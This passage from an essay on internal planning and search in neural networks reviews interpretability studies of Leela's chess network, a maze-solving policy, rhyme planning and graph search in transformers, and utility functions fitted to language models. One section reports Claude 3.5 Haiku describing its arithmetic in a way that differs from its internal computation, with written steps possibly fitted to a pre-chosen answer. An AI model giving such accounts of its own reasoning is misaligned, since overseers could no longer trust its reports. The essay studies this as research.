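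This is the best evidence that Leela's network considers more than one plan. But it does not isolate a score for either line of play, and the puzzles are unusual because both first moves are good. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

Even if the network looks ahead, its look-ahead may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) tested this in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, using a version of the *logit lens* to read out the move that the network would play at each layer. For each layer, they set the output of every later layer to zero, kept the rescaling steps between layers, and fed the result to the ordinary policy head.

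The moves they read out were recognisable chess. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured greedy captures and the middle layers favoured checks, before the final output settled on the correct knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the first had an Elo rating of 609, the second-to-last had 1,670, and the full network had 2,268. (On this scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.)

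Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move ranked first in some middle layer but not in the final output. They applied the filters from the 2024 study to the Lichess database and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could finish the winning line if someone else made the first move.

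Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, in which the player gives up material for a later gain. The correct first move gives check in 76.9% of them, but in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Of the winning lines, 45.6% end in checkmate.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the network's last attention step, with only the final feed-forward layer left to run. So most of the cases can't be explained by the correct move ranking first by luck in one of the network's many layers.

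Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker effects. Patching the third move's landing square still lowered the odds of the correct first move. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the single link in layer 12 reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

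Whether look-ahead put the correct move on top is less certain. The researchers tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links instead. Cutting both the link and a similar one in layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are lower bounds on how often the correct move's rank depended on look-ahead, because information about the third move can reach the first by other routes. Still, in many of the remaining puzzles, a simpler rule, such as favouring checks, might have been enough to rank the correct move first.

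### A preference for safe play

The network's quiet replies suggested that a preference for safety was displacing the sacrifices. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, an older version of another chess engine, that score features of a position such as king safety. For a feature c, they computed the average change that the moves favoured by layer ℓ would cause:

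$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\, \Delta c_m$$

where π_ℓ(m) is the layer's probability for move m and Δc_m is the change in the feature if the player makes that move. For example, suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice lowers it by 40. A layer that gives the quiet move 30% and the sacrifice 70% has an average of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 40 = −22. If a later layer reverses the two probabilities, the average becomes +2. Across real positions, the late layers moved in this direction. They put more weight on protecting the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

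To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, the researchers worked out which change to the activations would strengthen it in ordinary positions, then shifted the activations the opposite way. This worked best at layer 13, just before the final layer, when they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, its solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

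The preference for safety is thus strong enough to determine many of these moves. But with the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer, where there was no visible solution to recover. Some of the benefit may come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because so many winning moves are sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues also do not know how the network's weights implement the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran the causal tests on only one.

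### Whether the training target is to blame

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher probability of winning after the correct move than after the move the network plays. The researchers get these values by making each move on the board and running the network again on each new position. This is one step of search outside the network, so the network has not compared the two outcomes itself and ignored the result. At the puzzle position, the value head gives an average winning probability of only 21.6%, which rises to 75.6% once the correct move is on the board. A single pass therefore does not produce an evaluation clear enough to settle the choice of move.

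The training target does not seem to explain why the network forgets these sacrifices. The network learns to match the results of tree search, so the target would be at fault if the search also missed them. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search from the training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, while the network itself gives that move only 16.9% of its probability. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the second-to-last layer was closer to the search's result than the final layer was. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution, but it most likely never encountered them.

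A preference that fails on puzzles can still be sensible in ordinary games. Suppose 2% of possible sacrifices win, and look-ahead classifies 80% of the winning ones and 5% of the losing ones as winning. Then a sacrifice classified as winning actually wins only about 25% of the time (0.016/(0.016 + 0.049)), so the network does well to discount that classification. If half of the possible sacrifices win, as might be true in a set of puzzles, the figure rises to about 94%. This explanation fits the ratings, which show that the final layer makes the network much stronger overall.

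The full engine can usually correct the mistake by searching, but the correction takes longer because the network gives the sacrifice a low probability. Suppose c is 2, the quiet move has a value of 0, and the search provisionally assigns −0.2 to moves it has not tried. If the network gives the quiet move 60% and the sacrifice 5%, a search using the formula visits the quiet move 21 times before it first tries the sacrifice. With probabilities of 35% and 30%, it would try the sacrifice after one visit to the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that on forgotten puzzles the real engine needs less search if it takes its probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

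### Having a search without being governed by it

In thousands of positions, Leela's network doesn't play the move its look-ahead supports. Someone who saw only the final moves might wrongly conclude that the network can't find the sacrifices. Finding a search in a network therefore doesn't establish how much of the network's behaviour the search controls.

The forgotten checkmates are hard to reconcile with the idea that caution is part of how the network scores its plans, with a single standard deciding every move. A standard that ranked outcomes would put checkmate above everything else, including the safety of one's own king, which is irrelevant once the game is won. The late preference looks more like a heuristic about which *moves* tend to be good, competing with the look-ahead instead of using its results. This fits shard theory's picture of competing influences, although Sandmann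 and colleagues did not set out to test that theory.

### A maze network with more than one goal

An earlier study found a network whose behaviour no single goal could explain. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that another team had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

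Researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. From three distances in each maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. An agent that compared routes should choose by the number of steps, because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away. The result suggests instead that nearby cheese triggers the network to pursue it.

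About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with ones from mazes where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the most likely action at the split in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track it too.

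These edits may change where the network registers the cheese without changing its goals. Subtracting the pattern of activations that the cheese produces often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. Adding a different pattern made the network go to the corner more often, which is evidence of a separate pull towards it. The two edits also worked when combined. But adding more of the cheese pattern did not make the network seek cheese more, so the patterns do not simply set the strength of each goal.

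A later post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town that extended this work. Its author trained a smaller network to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks, and then reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, the network could have gone straight to the gem, but it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. It seems to have learned an order in which to pursue targets rather than a way to compare the outcomes of reaching them.

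Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the network go for the green key first in 94% of trials. Such edits can push activations outside their normal range, so they may not reproduce how the network normally switches targets. A gentler edit set the activations for some arms of the maze to zero. The network then avoided those arms in every test, although nothing blocked them. Some alignment proposals involve redirecting a network's search. These edits change where the network goes, but nobody has shown that it searches.

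### The two networks against the six conditions

| Condition | Leela's policy network | The cheese network |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate plans | Partly: where there are two good first moves, the continuations of both affect the choice | Not shown: the experiments found targets, not routes |
| Predicted outcomes | Partly: it represents some future moves and their effects, but the opponent's replies have little direct influence | Not shown |
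| An evaluation | Partly: a continuation adds support to its first move, but no one has isolated a score for a whole line | Not shown: distances predict which target it pursues, but this need not involve scoring outcomes |
| Selection by score | Suggestive evidence only | Not shown |
| A selection that decides the action | Sometimes: cutting a link can change the move, but safe-play preferences override many solutions | Not shown: editing a target often changes the route, but no one has found a selection between plans |
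| One evaluation that holds across situations | Unlikely: different mechanisms matter in different positions, and a late preference for safety can displace a winning line | Unlikely: it pursues the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others |

Most of the entries for the cheese network mark experiments that haven't been done. The network has to choose a turn at each junction, and it may do this by tracing routes through the maze internally. Researchers could train probes to predict which squares it will cross, as they did for Sokoban, and then close a corridor on the predicted route to see whether its activations already contained a second route.

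## Planning and search in language models

Leela's policy network chooses a move in a single pass through its layers. A language model produces only one *token*, a word or part of a word, in each pass. It then adds the token to the text and runs again, so a long answer can take thousands of passes. Search could therefore happen inside one pass, in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or in a separate program that runs the model many times and chooses among the results. If we find search in one of these places, we still know little about whether it happens in the others. A model that never compares options inside a pass could still compare them in its written reasoning, and a program could search using a model that does neither.

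### A rhyme chosen in advance

Much of the evidence about single passes comes from rhyming poems. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, already represented both "rabbit" and "habit". This suggests that the model did not improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

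The researchers found these words using *features*, patterns of activation that a second network had learned to pick out. Each feature mostly responds to one concept. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the features may have missed some of its plans.

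### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built on this result to define *latent planning*, which is planning that a language model does not write down. They say a model plans this way if an internal representation of a future word or concept causes the model both to produce that word later (*forward planning*) and to write a context that the word fits (*backward planning*).

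Their example of the difference is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would have written "is" before the name of any capital, so representing "Austin" did not influence its choice of "is". Similarly, a probe could predict the future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that model does not plan.

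Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". All five models were good at writing "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest also wrote "a" where "an" was correct. The middle two sometimes wrote "an" correctly, and only the model with 14 billion parameters did so more than 80% of the time. In a similar task, the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

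In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and strengthened other features that favour "an". Setting the planning features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had failed to write "an", multiplying these features by five made it more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same edits barely affected "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

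Hanna and Ameisen argue that the models don't just recall stock phrases such as "an accountant", because they also plan before "is 1 dog left", which is unlikely to be one. The edits had much weaker effects when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so much of the "accountant" feature's influence on "an" passes through intermediate steps rather than being direct.

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires planning only one word ahead. To test planning over a longer span, the researchers had the models complete 985 couplets. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, usually without much planning. It wrote most of the second line, and then, near the end, features that mark the end of a line of verse made it attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it needed to rhyme.

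Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning, in which a model chooses earlier words to lead up to a planned rhyme. They changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and let the models write a new second line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, and had each model complete both lines with the edit still in place. The models reached the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the words they had written under the edit had not made that rhyme more likely. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had features for a particular word shortly before writing it, as in the phrase "in the night".

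The Qwen models thus plan their rhymes forwards but show little sign of planning backwards, while Claude 3.5 Haiku does both, at least in some poems. Hanna and Ameisen guess that planning is demanding for a network, which learns it only after simpler ways to reduce its error run out. Ordinary training on text also does little to encourage planning. If a model would have written "a" before "accountant", training still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts the next word, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model does have to continue from its mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan.

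### Information that a model holds but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied which token positions hold information about an upcoming rhyme in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the activations at the line break to predict the rhyming word, which the model would write about eight tokens later. In ordinary prose, a probe trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the probes did far better, and their advantage over probes placed at the next token grew with model size in all three families.

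Then they used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or in "fear". Ma and Rui copied activations from the "fear" version into a run on the "fright" version and counted how often the model went on to write a rhyme for "fear". These are the results for four of the models when the researchers copied every layer at once, averaged over five pairs of prompts:

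| Model | Switched rhyme after a patch at the first line's last word | Switched rhyme after a patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The ten other models switched in at most 7% of cases after a patch at the line break, so only Gemma-3-27B passes the causal test there. The rest take the rhyme from the rhyme word itself, although a probe can read the rhyme at the line break in several of them. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may pick up the sound because it attends to the word before it, whether or not any later computation uses the result. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, probes found a signal but the patch had no effect.

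In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads transfer most of it. When the researchers copied only what those heads carried from one position to the other, the model switched rhymes 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they overwrote everything at the line break in the best single layer. These figures are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts. The test measures only the final rhyme, so it is evidence of forward planning but doesn't show whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme.

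In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had studied rhymes with a simpler kind of intervention and, according to Ma and Rui, found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word of the first line. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

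### Why a planned word is not a compared outcome

Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyming at least partly meets two of the six conditions. The model represents two candidate words, and the one it selects shapes the line. But to choose between "rabbit" and "habit" by their outcomes, the model would have to predict the line that each word leads to and rate those lines. The experiments show a simpler process, in which the sound of "grab it" activates words that rhyme with it. The most active word could then guide the line without any comparison of finished lines.

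An experiment could separate the two explanations by instructing the model not to use "like", "starving" and the other words that usually lead up to "rabbit", while still allowing "rabbit" itself. A model that predicts whole lines should tend to switch to "habit" at the line break, because the banned words make a line ending in "rabbit" harder to write, whereas a model that only retrieves a rhyme would keep "rabbit" and have trouble later in the line. Neither the study of Claude nor the studies of open models included a test like this.

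### Gradient descent inside a pass

Transformers may optimise in a more literal sense when they learn from examples in a prompt. Given several solved cases, a language model can often solve a new one without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues have argued that trained transformers can do it by performing gradient descent within a forward pass.

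Linear regression is the simplest case. Suppose a prompt gives pairs of numbers (x_i, y_i) and then a new number x, and the task is to predict its partner with a rule of the form y = wx. The error on the examples is half the sum of (wx_i − y_i)². If w starts at 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

$$w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad \hat{y} = wx = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

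A simplified attention head can compute the same result without calculating w explicitly. It multiplies the new number by each earlier x_i to get 3 and 6. It then weights the earlier answers, 2 and 4, by these products and scales the total, which gives 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6. More layers can perform further steps.

If lowering an error counts as optimisation, a transformer that does this is a mesa-optimiser of a kind. But its objective is only to fit w to the examples in the prompt. The calculation contains no actions and no prediction of what happens after the model outputs 6, so it does not rank states of the world. The same sum can also be described more simply as adding up the known answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one.

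### Learning to search a graph

Finding a route through a graph, a set of points (*vertices*) joined by links, is closer to choosing a plan. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to find paths in trees. The transformer works backwards from the goal, and each of its layers climbs one level of the tree. Since every vertex in a tree has only one parent, there is only one link to follow at each step. In other graphs, several links may lead to or from a vertex, and some of them lead to dead ends.

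For *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), researchers trained small transformers to read a graph as a list of one-way links, with a start and a goal, and to name the next vertex on a path between them. When the researchers generated the graphs at random, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and the trained network did badly even on goals five steps away. When they balanced the distances and removed all the patterns they could that let a network answer without searching, a six-layer network solved almost all new graphs of up to 41 vertices. A network trained on distances of up to 12 steps also handled 13 and 14, but not longer distances.

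The researchers altered attention weights and parts of the input to work out how the successful networks search. For example, a network might have to get from A to F in a graph with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F. Each vertex first stores the vertices one link away, so A stores B and C. In the next layer, each vertex adds whatever its stored vertices have stored, so A adds D and E, and C adds F. One layer later, A adds F. The network then chooses C as the next step, because C leads to F and B does not. Each layer that combines stored vertices in this way doubles the distance covered, so five such layers can reach 32 links.

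This mechanism comes closer to comparing outcomes than anything in the studies of rhyme. The network represents the places each possible next step can lead to, but it only has to detect whether the goal is among them and does not need to rank different goals.

The experiments also bear on what training selects for. Gradient descent found a search procedure when researchers carefully designed the training data to make heuristics useless, but nobody does this for the text that language models learn from. The networks had more difficulty learning the task as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not help. The researchers concluded that making transformers bigger will not by itself lead to robust search. This conclusion is a long extrapolation, because their networks were tiny compared with language models.

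### Search in written reasoning

A model that can write before it answers can spread the search over several passes. In *depth-first search*, the model follows one branch as far as it goes, returns from a dead end to the nearest vertex with an untried link, and continues from there. For the graph above, it might write A, B, D, B, A, C, E, F. The text records where it has been, so each pass only has to choose the next letter.

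*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough to look up the links that leave the current vertex. In the paper's construction, the first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the end of every link also carries the link's starting point. The second layer then uses these starting points to find the links that leave the current vertex. For a graph with N vertices and many links, a single layer could do this only if the amount of information it can deliver to one position grew at least as fast as N². With two layers, growth in proportion to N log N is enough.

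Extra layers let the network look ahead before it commits itself to a branch. With k layers (three or more), it can check for the goal up to

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

links away. Four layers give a horizon of three links, enough to see from A that F lies beyond C and to skip B. Ten layers give 129. Ma and Sojoudi caution that a longer horizon does not guarantee an efficient search in the worst case.

They also prove that an idealised form of gradient descent can teach a two-layer transformer depth-first search, and that the trained network works on new graphs. The training data in their proof are carefully chosen search traces, so the network learns from searches that have already been carried out. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the agent has to discover the tree as it moves, without being told when to branch or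 turn back. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that, in practice, writing out a depth-first search made the task easier to learn, but networks still had trouble with larger graphs.

These results concern what a transformer can do with its own text, and they don't establish whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Inside the network, however, one set of features had estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the result. Reasoning written before an answer can affect it, because the model processes the text so far on every later pass.

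But text that comes before an answer can mislead too. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a blog post about the Anthropic research, noticed that one of its examples of false mathematical reasoning resembles the way Claude plans rhymes. Claude first settles on a number and then finds steps that lead to it, much as it chooses "rabbit" and then writes a line that leads to that word. On this reading, the visible steps are part of a plan to arrive at a chosen answer, and a person who took them for a search would wrongly think they came before the choice of answer.

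### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues compared the actions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, with what they could decode from its activations. They gave the model a grid drawn in text, showing walls, a goal and the model's position. The model wrote some reasoning and chose one step, then repeated this until it reached the goal or ran out of moves. The researchers set its reasoning effort to low because otherwise it failed to finish reasoning about the hardest grids within 10,000 tokens.

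Arghal and colleagues varied the grids' size from 7×7 to 15×15 and their wall density from open space to mazes with no loops. All of the model's moves lay on a shortest route in open grids, but only 66.6% did in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was probably not relying on a preferred direction or a familiar layout.

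The model did respond to objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a key on it 67.3% of the time, though an agent that compared routes only by length would have no reason to prefer that one. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

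The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations at the end of the prompt. A linear probe identified only 39.1% of the cells in 11×11 grids, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 75.7%. The second probe can do more computation itself, but its only input was the activations, so they must have contained the information. The maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but were much less precise about walls.

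If the model acts on a blurred map, some of its mistakes might be sensible moves on that map. Arghal and colleagues checked this by working out the best moves on each decoded map:

| Density of walls | Moves that were best in the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
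| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Across all grids, the decoded map accounted for 57.9% of the mistakes. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid and not from a lack of direction towards the goal. That seems plausible for open grids, though the figure somewhat overstates how much the maps explain. In open space, two of the four moves often lie on a shortest route, so even a map with the goal in a random place would make many mistakes look sensible. The real grid also predicts the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded one, and the decoded maps explain the fewest mistakes in dense mazes, where finding a route takes the most planning.

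Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not use one predicted move to guess the next. Before the model had written its reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time, but routes often run straight for several squares, so a probe that learned only this pattern would also beat random guessing. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but its accuracy on sequences of five or more fell below the earlier figures. Accuracy at decoding the map also fell, from about 75% to 60%. Writing out the reasoning seems to have prepared the model for its next step but weakened its representation of the wider route.

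A probe could also estimate the distance to the goal, with an average error of about three steps. A planner would need this kind of information to evaluate positions. But the probe estimated the distance from the agent's current square, and nobody has shown that the model computes the distance from each square it could move to and compares those distances.

The causal tests did not settle whether the model uses its map. The researchers took activations from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal somewhere else and copied them in, one layer at a time. In 456 attempts, the model never changed its move. When they copied all the layers at once, the model always changed its move, but overwriting every layer at the tokens that describe the grid is much like showing the model the other grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers, and leave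 the causal link between maps and moves open.

They also tried grids in which most squares stayed hidden until the agent came near. These grids most require a model to remember branches and return to them, and GPT-OSS-20B did badly. Even with its reasoning effort set to high, it retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. A larger version, GPT-OSS-120B, rarely mentioned backtracking either. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model from late 2025, avoided the walls but otherwise made the same mistakes. The researchers suspect that practice in mathematics and programming had not carried over to mazes. If so, the same models might compare options more when they reason in writing about a proof, and newer models may well do better in mazes.

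### Programs that search with a language model

Developers can also build the search around the model, as they did around the network in the full Leela engine. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* names Tree of Thoughts and Language Agent Tree Search as examples. In a simple version, a program prompts the model to suggest three possible next steps in a proof and then to score each one, say 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The program develops the first step further, but returns to the second if every continuation scores below 0.4.

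Researchers can find this search without a probe, because the candidates, the scores and the rule for choosing are all in the program's code and records. The search belongs to the combined system, so it disappears when the model runs alone. It is also limited by the quality of the scores, which may come from the same model that proposed the steps.

Search of this kind is easiest where the program can abandon a branch without lasting effects. An agent on the web often has to explore by acting, because it can't see where a page leads until it opens it, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. In Demski's terms, such an agent can use selection to choose among imagined steps, but is limited to control once it takes real ones.

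### Language models against the six conditions

Because the evidence differs so much between the three places, language models need a separate score for each:

| Condition | Within one pass | In written reasoning | In a search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate plans | Partly: Claude 3.5 Haiku represents two possible rhymes, but these are words and not whole plans | Possible, but the models in the hidden grids rarely went back to earlier options | Yes: the program stores several |
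| Predicted outcomes | Weak evidence: a probe can read some of one route in advance, but not where other routes lead | Possible, but the models in the hidden grids mostly considered only the next step | Often: the model predicts them or the program tries them out |
| An evaluation | Not shown: a probe can estimate the present distance to the goal, but no one has found scores for alternatives | Not shown in the grid worlds | Yes: each candidate gets a score |
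| Selection by score | Not shown | Not shown in the grid worlds | Yes |
| A selection that decides the action | Partly: planned words and rhymes affect the output in some models, but without a demonstrated comparison | Uncertain: the text can influence the answer, or the model can fit it to an answer it has already chosen | Yes |
| One evaluation that holds across situations | Unlikely in the Qwen models, which use different mechanisms for different tasks | Not shown | Only if the program scores every task by the same standard |

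The small graph networks would score higher than the language models in the first column, since they represent where each possible step leads and choose one that reaches the goal. However, they were trained only on this kind of task. Hanna and Ameisen expect a language model to learn planning piecemeal, starting with the common tasks that most affect its training error. A model could therefore learn to plan for "an" without learning to plan a couplet.

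Hanna and Ameisen's method also limits which models researchers can check, because it needs a second network trained on the model's activations, and few of these networks are publicly available for large models. They could not use it to study more complex planning because Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such tasks.

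## What behaviour shows about goals and utilities

Few outsiders can inspect the internals of the largest language models, so most evidence about the models' goals comes from their behaviour. Behaviour that fits a utility function can come from search, heuristics or imitation. Suppose a model says it would rather a charity saved ten people than five. It might have searched, by predicting both outcomes and scoring them, followed a heuristic that favours the larger number, or imitated the answer people usually give in its training text. All three would produce the same ranking without cycles. A rule that always picked the option with the longer description would also produce a ranking without cycles.

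Behaviour can still show whether a ranking survives a change in the question, and whether it affects anything besides answers to questions about preferences.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have utility functions that become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Each model had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

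An ordinary utility function can't describe a model that picks x over y seven times in ten, because it would have the model pick the better outcome every time. The researchers therefore used a *random-utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome o varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ_o, with variance σ_o². If the variation follows a normal distribution, the model's choice between x and y depends on z, the gap between their means relative to their combined spread:

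$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi(z)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, then z is 1 and the model picks x about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, z is 0.5 and the model picks x about 69% of the time. The researchers chose the means and variances that best matched each model's answers, then checked whether these numbers predicted its answers about other pairs.

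As the models grew, the predictions became more accurate and the models' preferences contained fewer cycles. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, two of the eight possible results would be cycles, a rate of 25%. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Some other tests come closer to testing for maximisation. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. These models also tended to value a starting situation according to where it was likely to lead. This pattern largely disappeared when the researchers used implausible probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

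Each result has an explanation that doesn't involve search. Human-written text presents hard work as good, so a model could learn its value without predicting that it leads to a promotion. A question about which painting to save is close to the original question about preferences. Linear probes predicted the fitted utilities from the models' activations, but this doesn't show that the models use that information to choose.

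In the same study, the researchers had a model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One network can thus produce very different rankings when the prompt names a different person, so the ranking it gives as an ordinary assistant may also belong to a character it has learned to play.

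A newer model also showed this coherence. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to compare 144 teaching scenarios, collecting ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs. The model's preferences were 99.78% transitive, and a fitted utility function matched 92.79% of them. But a third of the scenarios followed a principle of good teaching and another third contradicted one, so many of the comparisons were easy.

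### Neutral answers, option order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries using a four-point scale without a neutral answer and a five-point scale with one. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on the four-point scale, but answered "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

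This shows that the ranking of countries depends on the question, but it leaves two explanations open. The forced choice may have created a preference that the model otherwise lacks, or the model may have learned to give a socially acceptable answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model asked directly may deny preferring people from one country. People can sincerely endorse equality and still favour one group when they have to choose quickly.

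The forced format also makes it impossible to tell indifference from a gap in the agent's preferences, like the one between the violin and the painting. An experimenter could look for a gap by offering a choice between ten lives in one country and eleven in another, with a neutral answer available. A model that was indifferent between ten lives in each country should choose the eleven, while a model with a gap might still answer "No preference".

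A related problem is that some models answer "A" whichever outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how models express indifference when the format doesn't let them state it, and they count such answers as a 50–50 split. A utility function then fits the models' other choices better, which supports their interpretation. But the function describes an average over two versions of each question, and the model's answer to either version may depend entirely on the order.

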